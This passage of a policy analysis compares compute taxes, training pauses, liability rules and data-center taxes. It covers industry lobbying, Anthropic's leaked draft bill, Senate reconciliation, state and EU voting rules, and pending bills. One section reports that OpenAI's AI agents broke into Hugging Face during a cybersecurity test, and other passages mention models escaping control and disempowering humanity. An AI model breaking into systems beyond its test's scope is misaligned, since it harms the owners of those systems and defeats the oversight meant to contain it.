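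In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a tax that would require big companies to put shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value into a fund for American adults each year. The tax would dilute shareholders but add nothing to the price of a training run, so it would slow AI much less than a compute tax that raised the same sum. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Altman has since told *The Atlantic* that he no longer believes as strongly in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. That change concerns how to spend revenue, so it doesn't show whether he would fight a tax on compute.

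### Liability splits the developers

A compute tax would charge every large developer for the same activity, but the cost of liability depends on how much harm each company expects to cause and how well it can defend itself in court. In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill to shield AI developers from liability, while Anthropic opposed it.

OpenAI's support for a liability shield is what one would expect from a company that wants to lower its costs. Anthropic opposed the shield, which would have protected it too, perhaps because it thought the shield would make AI less safe, or because it expected liability to hurt less careful competitors more than itself. Either motive would make it a possible ally for someone defending existing liability law, but its opposition to the shield doesn't show that it would support strict liability.

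PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Legislators writing liability or audit rules can therefore hope to divide the companies, but they have less reason to expect this with a compute tax because every frontier developer would have to pay it.

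### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft shows in unusual detail which burdens one developer would accept. Anthropic offered to test its models, report incidents and submit to outside evaluators, all of which cost money, but it offered much less on the government's power to stop a model.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked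 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. It also defines a "critical safety incident" by four separate triggers, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of them require no actual harm. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that Anthropic's draft made models much harder to block and set no licensing standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

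Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, and he preferred its terms on evaluators' access to information. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the shutdown power if they feared a president would abuse it. Washington had used such a power against Anthropic in June, forcing it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. thezvi's interpretation is harsher than Bullock's and holds that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

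Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's published framework into legal language and left out some measures the company would like enacted. He said the draft was meant to let Commerce ask a court to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He also said the draft preserves state common law on liability, which is consistent with the company's opposition to SB 3444. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his statement at length.

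The draft counts against a simple reading of Buchanan and Tullock, because Anthropic accepted new costs and tried to narrow a power to prohibit. But those costs are small for the companies concerned. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Paying an evaluator would barely affect such a company's plans, so Anthropic's acceptance of that cost doesn't show that it would accept a compute tax heavy enough to slow it down.

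When a company writes a bill's first draft, it can leave out the strongest provisions, so comparing later versions with that draft can understate how much the bill was diluted.

### Where the money went

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, while the $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a different accounting rule from the other two.

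Their filings list child safety, export controls, copyright, cybersecurity tests and oversight of AI safety. Anthropic also listed a bill that would make data center developers pay electricity costs that households now pay. That bill would raise the cost of building data centers, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a listed topic doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed the measure. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) names the main issues for the first half of the year as rules for releasing new models, data center policy and the publication of models' parameters, and does not include a compute tax among them.

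Campaign spending was far larger. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated AI money in the November midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, spent at least $54 million in favor of light federal regulation. Public First, which favors stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That gap reverses if one adds what the same donors gave elsewhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

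The networks disagreed over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule. The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, who lost, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version Lau and colleagues describe would have required safety plans and incident reports and prohibited the release of "high-risk models".

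So the law that attracted the most money included a conditional prohibition, though Leading the Future's stated complaint was that state laws would form a patchwork and help China. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the networks' advertisements were usually about Trump instead of AI regulation.

None of these accounts describes a campaign against a compute tax or strict liability, but that doesn't show that companies mind them less. Lobbyists spend money on bills that might pass, and in 2026 those bills concerned model releases and the powers of states. A compute tax with a serious chance of passing could draw opposition from the same donors.

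A donation also doesn't show what a candidate will do. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary before the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He then co-sponsored a bill that safety advocates prefer to Anthropic's.

### What support for slowing down commits them to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, warning that AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

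Evaluators can find dangers, but they cause delay only if someone must act on their findings. Coordination could slow companies directly, but no company can achieve it alone. As in the three-company example, each gains by expanding while the others hold back, so companies might sincerely want a limit that binds all of them and still refuse to adopt one by themselves. They may also need permission to discuss such a limit. According to Infobae, OpenAI's recent lobbying covered antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors, which is much narrower than permission to agree on a slower pace.

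On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House in which they promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Infobae's account mentions no tax, no new liability and no limit on training.

A month after Amodei's essay, Cimino said in his statement on the leaked bill that some of the essay's ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to convert them into policy language. That is a plausible reason for leaving them out of the draft, but it left legislators without text on those ideas to vote on. To find out whether a company will support a pause, an advocate can ask it for the compute threshold, the starting date, the enforcing agency and the rule for ending the pause, and whether it would accept a tax that caused an equal delay. A company that accepts the pause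 but rejects the tax is behaving as Buchanan and Tullock would predict, though it may also sincerely doubt that a tax would work.

Pressure from employees has already affected political spending. After the Bores race, OpenAI staff objected strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. The donation would have been more than four times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending on federal lobbying in their record quarter.

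## Choosing the route to enactment: who can pass what, and by what vote

A tax on AI can be easier to enact than a pause on training in the US but harder in California or the European Union, because the number of votes a company needs to block a measure depends on the measure and the place. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a pause, but blocking a tax can take half the chamber. In California, fewer lawmakers are needed to block a tax than a pause, and in the European Union a single government can block a tax.

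### The Senate's shortcut for taxes

Senators can debate most bills for as long as they like, so a minority can prevent a vote by refusing to end the debate. This tactic is the filibuster, and overcoming it takes 60 votes.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a tax bill by a simple majority, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025) describes the steps. The House and Senate first adopt the same budget resolution, which gives named committees targets for changing spending, revenue or the debt limit. The committees write provisions to meet their targets, and the budget committees usually combine them into one bill. The Senate can debate that bill for only 20 hours, so ending the debate doesn't take 60 votes. Between 1980 and early 2025 Congress enacted 23 reconciliation bills, on average 152 days after adopting the budget resolution. Each resolution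 allows only one bill that changes revenue, so a compute tax would compete with the majority's other tax plans for a place in that bill.

The Byrd rule keeps most other legislation out of these bills. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision is "extraneous" if it meets any of six descriptions:

1. It doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
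2. It increases spending or reduces revenue when the committee has missed its target.
3. It falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee responsible for that part of the bill.
4. Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects.
5. It would increase the deficit in years after those the bill covers, and nothing in the same part of the bill makes up the difference.
6. It changes Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

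A senator has to object to the provision. The presiding officer then rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, an expert on the chamber's rules. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead. Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes.

The fourth test causes the most trouble. In 2015 House Republicans voted to repeal the requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. Repealing this and a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian considered that sum small compared with a policy affecting 270 million people. She advised that a reconciliation bill could neither create nor repeal such a requirement. Senate Republicans then proposed to keep the requirement but reduce the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero, and she did not object.

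An insurance mandate for AI developers would probably fail in the same way. A tax on uninsured developers would have a better chance, provided its revenue was more than incidental. A pause or a strict liability rule would more clearly fail, because neither directly changes spending or taxes, and any effect on tax receipts would be a side effect.

An ordinary compute tax should pass these tests. But if Congress set the rate high enough to end all training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the tax on those runs would raise nothing, and its sponsors would struggle to show that it belonged in a budget bill. To be safe under the Byrd rule, a tax has to leave enough of the taxed activity to raise money, which limits how much it can slow that activity.

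Congress has already used reconciliation to raise costs for oil and gas producers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed the Senate 51 to 50 without Republican support, included a charge on methane emissions that started at $900 per metric ton. Three years later, Republicans used reconciliation to postpone the charge to 2034. A pause that won 60 votes would need 60 votes to repeal, so it might survive a change of majority that a tax would not. The fifth test gives a tax some protection, because permanently repealing it would reduce revenue in later years and the majority would have to find the money elsewhere.

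The tax's advantage also depends on the filibuster, which a majority of senators can abolish. Without it, a pause would need no more votes than a tax. When Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called on them to "Abolish the filibuster", as Common Dreams' *'A Total Shellacking'* reported.

### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

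In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have restricted regulators rather than AI developers, but it is still useful evidence of what happens when lawmakers try to pass a non-fiscal rule through reconciliation. Before the committee had debated the text, PYMNTS relayed a Bloomberg report that the ban was unlikely to survive because reconciliation provisions must be mainly fiscal.

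Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that states would have had to comply to receive funds from a $42.45 billion federal broadband program, to which the bill added $500 million. The ban then passed the first test because it changed the terms on which the government spends.

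The parliamentarian approved the new version, then reopened her review because Democrats feared that it put the whole program at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell accused Cruz of holding the $42 billion "hostage". The parliamentarian decided that the condition could apply only to the additional $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). To comply with the Byrd rule, a requirement on every state had become a funding condition that states could decline. The money averages about $10 million per state, which a large state could easily refuse in order to keep its AI laws.

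Arnold and Bullock (2025) also objected, in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, that the text seemed to let private companies rely on the moratorium in court, either to sue a state or to defend themselves against one. They argued that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for companies that are not parties to the grant cannot. They thought a small amendment would fix this. The same reasoning would make it hard to attach a right to sue AI developers to a federal grant, because removing that right would defeat the provision's purpose.

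Cruz also agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Since even Cruz voted to remove it, the margin overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium all along.

The Byrd rule weakened the moratorium, but opposition that included many Republicans defeated it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Some Republican senators valued their states' AI laws or worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The measure failed despite being the top priority of companies including Microsoft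 and Meta, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) notes.

Advocates of a pause could copy Cruz's method by offering a tax break for data center equipment only to companies that keep their training runs below a threshold. If this provision passed the Byrd rule, it would work more like a tax than a pause, because a company could give up the tax break and exceed the threshold.

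### The president's signature

Reconciliation avoids the filibuster but not the president's veto. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of the members voting in each house agree. Trump has vetoed 12 bills over his two terms, and Congress has overridden one, according to Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy*.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, as GZERO Media's *Hard Number* reports. If they stay united and every senator votes, they can pass a reconciliation bill without Republicans, but they need four Republicans to end a filibuster on an ordinary bill. Either kind of bill would then need Trump's signature or the votes of eleven Republican senators to override his veto.

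On November 20, 2026, Trump said of data centers, "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off," the Associated Press reported. He wanted communities to negotiate with the companies for payments including lower utility bills, money for teachers and cash for residents, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He did not propose a federal tax on data centers in the United States. That same day he promised to veto Democrats' bills for the rest of his term, but said the threat could lead to deals (Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026)).

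A national moratorium on data centers would contradict this position, so Trump would almost certainly veto it. He didn't mention a pause on training, but he wants more data centers so that the United States stays ahead of China, and he could make the same argument against a pause. His statement supports making companies pay, so he might sign a federal charge that covered a data center's local costs. He probably wouldn't sign a tax heavy enough to reduce building, since he also said, "We want them to build it here." He didn't mention liability or insurance, and a bill on either would still need 60 votes in the Senate before reaching him.

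The energy bill that the Senate had passed the day before shows how much those two aims can differ. It would make data centers pay for their energy and for grid upgrades, but also shorten the reviews that delay power plants and transmission lines. Trump praised it because he expects "tremendous amounts of new building".

Trump also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. Combined with a domestic tax, this could reduce leakage, because a company that built in Mexico to avoid the domestic tax would still be taxed. On its own, it would mostly encourage companies to build in the United States. Trump gave no rate or date, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress.

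The president has to accept or reject a bill as a whole, so sponsors can put a tax he dislikes into a bill he wants. The law firm Mayer Brown considers a separate data center tax unlikely to pass, but its paper *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) identifies several bills that could include one. Renewing the highway program will require more than $100 billion in new revenue. Congress will have to raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027, and Trump will want to extend the tax breaks on tips and overtime that expire at the end of 2028. Lawmakers could attach a pause to the same bills, but unlike a tax, it wouldn't help pay for them.

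### Where a tax needs more votes than a ban

In California, a tax increase needs more votes than most other bills, the reverse of the order in the U.S. Senate. Article XIII A of the state constitution requires two-thirds of all members of each house to approve any law that makes any taxpayer pay a higher tax, which is 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators. Article IV requires only a majority for most other bills, or 41 Assembly members and 21 senators.

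Democrats began the 2025–26 session with 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats. Without Republican votes, they could have passed a compute tax while losing up to six of their own votes in the Assembly and three in the Senate. For a pause, they could have lost up to 19 and nine. An industry with no hope of persuading half the legislature might well persuade seven Assembly Democrats, which would be enough to block the tax if no Republicans voted for it.

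California's legislature can pass some charges by a simple majority, because the state constitution doesn't count a fee as a tax if it covers only the reasonable cost of licensing or inspecting a business. The state could charge frontier developers for the inspectors who check their models, but a fee limited to roughly what the inspectors cost would be too small to slow the companies noticeably. Voters can also raise a state tax by a simple majority on a ballot initiative.

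The gap is wider in the European Union. Articles 113 and 115 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require all 27 governments to agree before the EU harmonizes taxes. Article 114, which covers most rules for the single market, excludes tax measures. Malta, with roughly half a million people, could therefore block an EU compute tax. In 2019, governments including Ireland, Sweden and Denmark blocked an EU tax on the revenue of large digital companies, though France and several other countries then introduced their own.

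The AI Act's bans on particular uses of AI, in Article 5, passed under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. This requires a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population). Ambassadors from all 27 countries endorsed the final text in February 2024, so the Act might also have passed under a unanimity rule. But France, Germany and Italy had resisted strict rules for general-purpose models, and with a veto, any one of them could have insisted on removing those rules.

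The EU can also pass liability rules by qualified majority, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive despite that low voting threshold.

### Routes that need no new law

An executive order can take effect without a vote, but it must rest on a power that the constitution or an existing law gives the executive, and a later president or governor can revoke it. Executives can often use such powers to stop an activity, as New York's governor did with large data centers, but they generally can't create a tax. A prohibition is therefore usually easier than a tax to impose without the legislature. The federal suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the Trump administration's rules that November restricting remote access to advanced American chips were also executive actions.

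A president can persuade companies to accept costs voluntarily. According to *What Trump Did and Didn’t Say About AI* (Kliger, 2026), Trump announced in February 2026 that he had negotiated a "ratepayer protection pledge" under which large technology companies would provide the power for their new data centers. The pledge is not a tax, and a company can reduce the cost of complying by finding cheaper power instead of building less.

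Local governments can stop a data center by refusing a zoning change or a building permit, and in many places residents can vote on it directly. Voters supported limits in 53 of the 54 local data center measures decided by November 20, 2026, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, cited by IBTimes UK. Some of these votes stopped a project and others only expressed opposition. State utility regulators can raise data centers' costs without a new tax, because they set the electricity rates data centers pay. Kliger notes that Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission after promising to put guardrails on data center growth.

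Liability has its own route through the courts, which already apply negligence law to harms from new technologies and can make the law stricter without a legislature. In 1963, California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a power tool. A court could do something similar for AI, but only after someone is harmed and sues, and a legislature can overturn the result. The liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois would have limited such suits in advance.

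### Bans written as taxes

American lawmakers have sometimes used a tax to forbid something. In 1865 Congress wanted people to use notes from federally chartered banks, so it put a 10 percent tax on notes issued by state-chartered banks. The value of state bank notes in circulation fell from about $143 million that year to under $5 million in 1867. Veazie Bank, in Maine, refused to pay and argued that Congress was using the tax to destroy its business. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). It held that courts can't reject a tax for being too high and that Congress could have restricted the notes directly under its power over the currency. The tax put an end to state bank notes, but state banks survived and increasingly offered checking accounts instead.

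In 1912 Congress used the same method against white phosphorus matches, which caused a disfiguring jaw disease in factory workers. At the time, the Supreme Court treated manufacturing as a matter for the states, so Congress could not confidently ban production. Instead, it taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unprofitable, and banned imports and exports. Manufacturers could switch easily because the Diamond Match Company had given up its patent on a safer chemical. A frontier developer has no comparable substitute for a large training run, so it would fight a prohibitive tax harder.

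The Court set a limit in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). After the justices struck down a federal ban on goods made with child labor, Congress imposed a 10 percent tax on the annual profits of companies that employed children. The Court ruled that this was a penalty. A company owed the same share whether it employed one child for a day or 500 for a year. It owed nothing if it didn't know the child was underage, a condition typical of punishments. Labor Department inspectors could also enter its factories.

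Little of that limit remains. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937) the Court upheld a tax of $200 a year on firearms dealers, and in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950) it upheld a marijuana tax of $100 an ounce that Congress clearly meant to be prohibitive. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) it upheld the health insurance penalty as a tax after considering the same features it had examined in *Drexel*. The penalty was usually lower than the price of insurance, people owed it whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule, and the tax authority collected it. The Court added that a charge could still be so punitive that it was no longer a tax.

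A compute tax at a fixed rate per FLOP would look like a tax by these standards. A charge of 10 percent of annual profits on any company that knowingly trains one model above 10²⁷ FLOP would look much more like the charge in *Drexel*. Even that might survive, because the Court has interpreted Congress's power over interstate commerce far more broadly since the 1930s, so Congress could probably ban such training directly. Today the main reason to write a ban as a tax is to avoid the 60-vote requirement, and the Byrd rule is a bigger obstacle to that than the courts are.

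| Instrument | Route | Vote needed | Main blocking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, token or data center tax | US budget reconciliation | Simple majority in each house | Veto; Byrd rule if the tax raises little |
| Pause, construction ban, strict liability or insurance mandate | Ordinary US bill | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house | Filibuster, then veto |
| Any federal measure the president rejects | Veto override | Two-thirds of members voting in each house | Republican senators |
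| Tax | California legislature | 54 of 80 and 27 of 40 | A few members of the majority party |
| Ban, liability rule or insurance mandate | California legislature | 41 of 80 and 21 of 40 | Governor's veto |
| Tax | EU law | All 27 governments | Any one government |
| Ban or liability rule | EU law | 15 of 27 governments with 65% of the population, and a majority in Parliament | Four governments with more than 35% of the population |
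| Pause or construction ban | Executive order | None | Limits of existing powers; revocation by a successor |
| Construction ban | Local permit or ballot measure | Usually a majority of the council or of voters | State law; construction elsewhere |
| Negligence or strict liability | Court ruling under existing tort law | No legislative vote | Need for an injured plaintiff; a later liability shield |

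## Taxes and construction bans: what was proposed and what passed

By late November 2026 Congress had enacted neither a tax on AI nor a ban on developing it. States and towns had passed more measures, but almost all of them concerned data centers. Several politicians proposed or decided on both kinds of measure within a few months, which allows a more direct comparison of the two than most of the evidence so far.

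### Sponsors who proposed both

In 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, each sponsored both a tax and a prohibition. Because each man sponsored both, his reputation can't explain any difference in how far the two measures get.

Most companies would probably pay the tax in Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on their revenue, although news reports call it a token tax. The bill would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, as Osmonbekov explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). A company that sells $1 billion of tokens and has no other AI revenue would owe $30 million, because the tax on its tokens would be only $20 million. The token rate would apply only if a company's tokens were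 worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gives much of its AI away inside other products.

Both rates rise with unemployment, and the tax would start a year after enactment, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that a company running an openly available model would owe the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Companies could use such models to avoid an ordinary token tax, and this provision would prevent some of that avoidance.

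A 3 percent charge would do little to slow frontier research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a tax of that size on revenue from model use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Osmonbekov's question about the proposed taxes. The rates rise only after people have lost their jobs, so the tax is lightest while companies are still developing the models that might replace workers. Casar's stated aims in The American Prospect are to slow job loss and pay for a jobs program. Two Democrats and no Republicans joined him when he introduced the bill on August 6, according to the U.S. House's official record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The House sent it to two committees.

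Seven weeks later Casar introduced a far stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), a day after Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493. The bill would pause development of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports.

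The threshold is low by current standards. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as much computing to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would begin at roughly the level proposed in that year's open letter. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold but lets developers that cross it continue training, with added duties such as testing and reporting.

The bill's permanent ban is harder to interpret. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, or one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second definition might already cover products on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced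 the ban, and that the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a court ruled that the definition covered such a model, every business that relied on it would have a reason to oppose the ban. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors without endorsing their bill and asked for a more measured approach.

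Sanders's older proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, dates from March 25 and would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very dense server racks. The moratorium has no end date, and construction could resume only after Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products, job losses, electricity bills and sharing AI companies' wealth with the public.

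S. 4214 sets no fine or prison term, but the energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill is much tougher on data center construction moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips and servers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at present is probably every country.

In June Sanders proposed a tax that could meet the moratorium's condition about sharing wealth. Under S. 4825, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts would give half their equity to a public fund. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, notes that a company that failed to pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax. Companies would pay the tax only once. Like the share tax Altman proposed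 in 2021, it wouldn't make a training run more expensive, though investors who feared a second levy might put in less money.

The bill would also require each AI business to separate from any other business within 90 days, with no shared directors and no owner engaged in non-AI work. This clause could delay AI development more than the tax. Google, for example, can now pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. Under the bill, it would have to spin that research off into a new company, which would have to find its own investors.

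Sanders had no cosponsor for the moratorium or the equity tax when he introduced them, according to the moratorium's text and Fortune (2026). This doesn't show that the two are equally hard to enact, because all of these bills had almost no chance while Republicans controlled Congress, and a member gained little by cosponsoring one. Reporters were equally pessimistic about both kinds of bill. Roll Call (2026) described the equity tax as unlikely to become law under Republican control, and the Associated Press gave the superintelligence ban little chance. All of the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

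### After the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. Within days Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had drafted the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would also require companies to build the technical means to obey such orders. When Sanders announced the superintelligence ban in September, he argued that AI companies' own leaders admitted they were losing control of their technology.

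The proposals that responded to dangerous behavior by AI systems called for powers to stop models, not for taxes. By late May, Casar and Senator Elizabeth Warren were already calling for taxes on AI to help workers, Common Dreams reported, and Sanders introduced his equity tax a month before the disclosure. Casar's bill came after the disclosure, but it is about unemployment.

That is to be expected, because a shutdown order could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while a 3 percent tax would have left them running. Anyone who plans to use the next incident to pass a compute tax will probably find that lawmakers think of a shutdown power first. But timing alone can't show how much the incidents influenced Sanders, who was worried much earlier. The findings in his March bill quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

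The Kill Switch Act also won a Republican's support, unlike the superintelligence ban. The power it grants applies only to models that officials judge dangerous, and such a narrow prohibition is easier to support than one that stops a whole industry's research.

### Seven ways to tax a data center

Most federal tax proposals concern data centers. Some would create a new tax, others would remove a tax break, and several would do both. *Bonus depreciation* lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. *Opportunity Zones* are poor areas where investors get relief from capital gains tax. The table draws on accounts by Mayer Brown, Thomson Reuters and the law firm Akin (*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026).

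| Sponsor | Main provision | Rate or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Ron Wyden (D) | Excise tax on data centers' gross revenue, and loss of several tax breaks | Rate left open; higher for hyperscalers |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego (D) | Excise tax on gross revenue, and loss of tax breaks | 10% |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas (D) | Excise tax on electricity, for data centers above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
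| Sen. Bernie Moreno (R) | Excise tax on incentives from state and local governments | 100% of the incentive |
| Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | No Opportunity Zone benefits | All data centers |
| Sen. Mark Warner (D) | No bonus depreciation for AI data centers | Exempts buildings with a high environmental rating |
| Rep. Kristen McDonald Rivet (D) | No bonus depreciation or Opportunity Zone benefits | Above 50 megawatts |

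The rates are a poor guide to how much each proposal would slow construction. In the earlier example of an operator with sales of $100 and costs of $90, Gallego's 10 percent tax would take the entire profit if the operator couldn't raise prices. Moreno's 100 percent tax would cost the operator nothing unless it had received an incentive. A company with a $50 million tax break from a county would owe $50 million to the Treasury, so it would gain nothing from the break. Moreno's tax would cancel the benefit of local subsidies, but a data center would be no more expensive than in a state that offered none.

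Salinas's tax would apply to many sites but charge each one little compared with what it costs to build. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it would owe about $8.8 million a year. Building such a site costs billions of dollars, including its chips.

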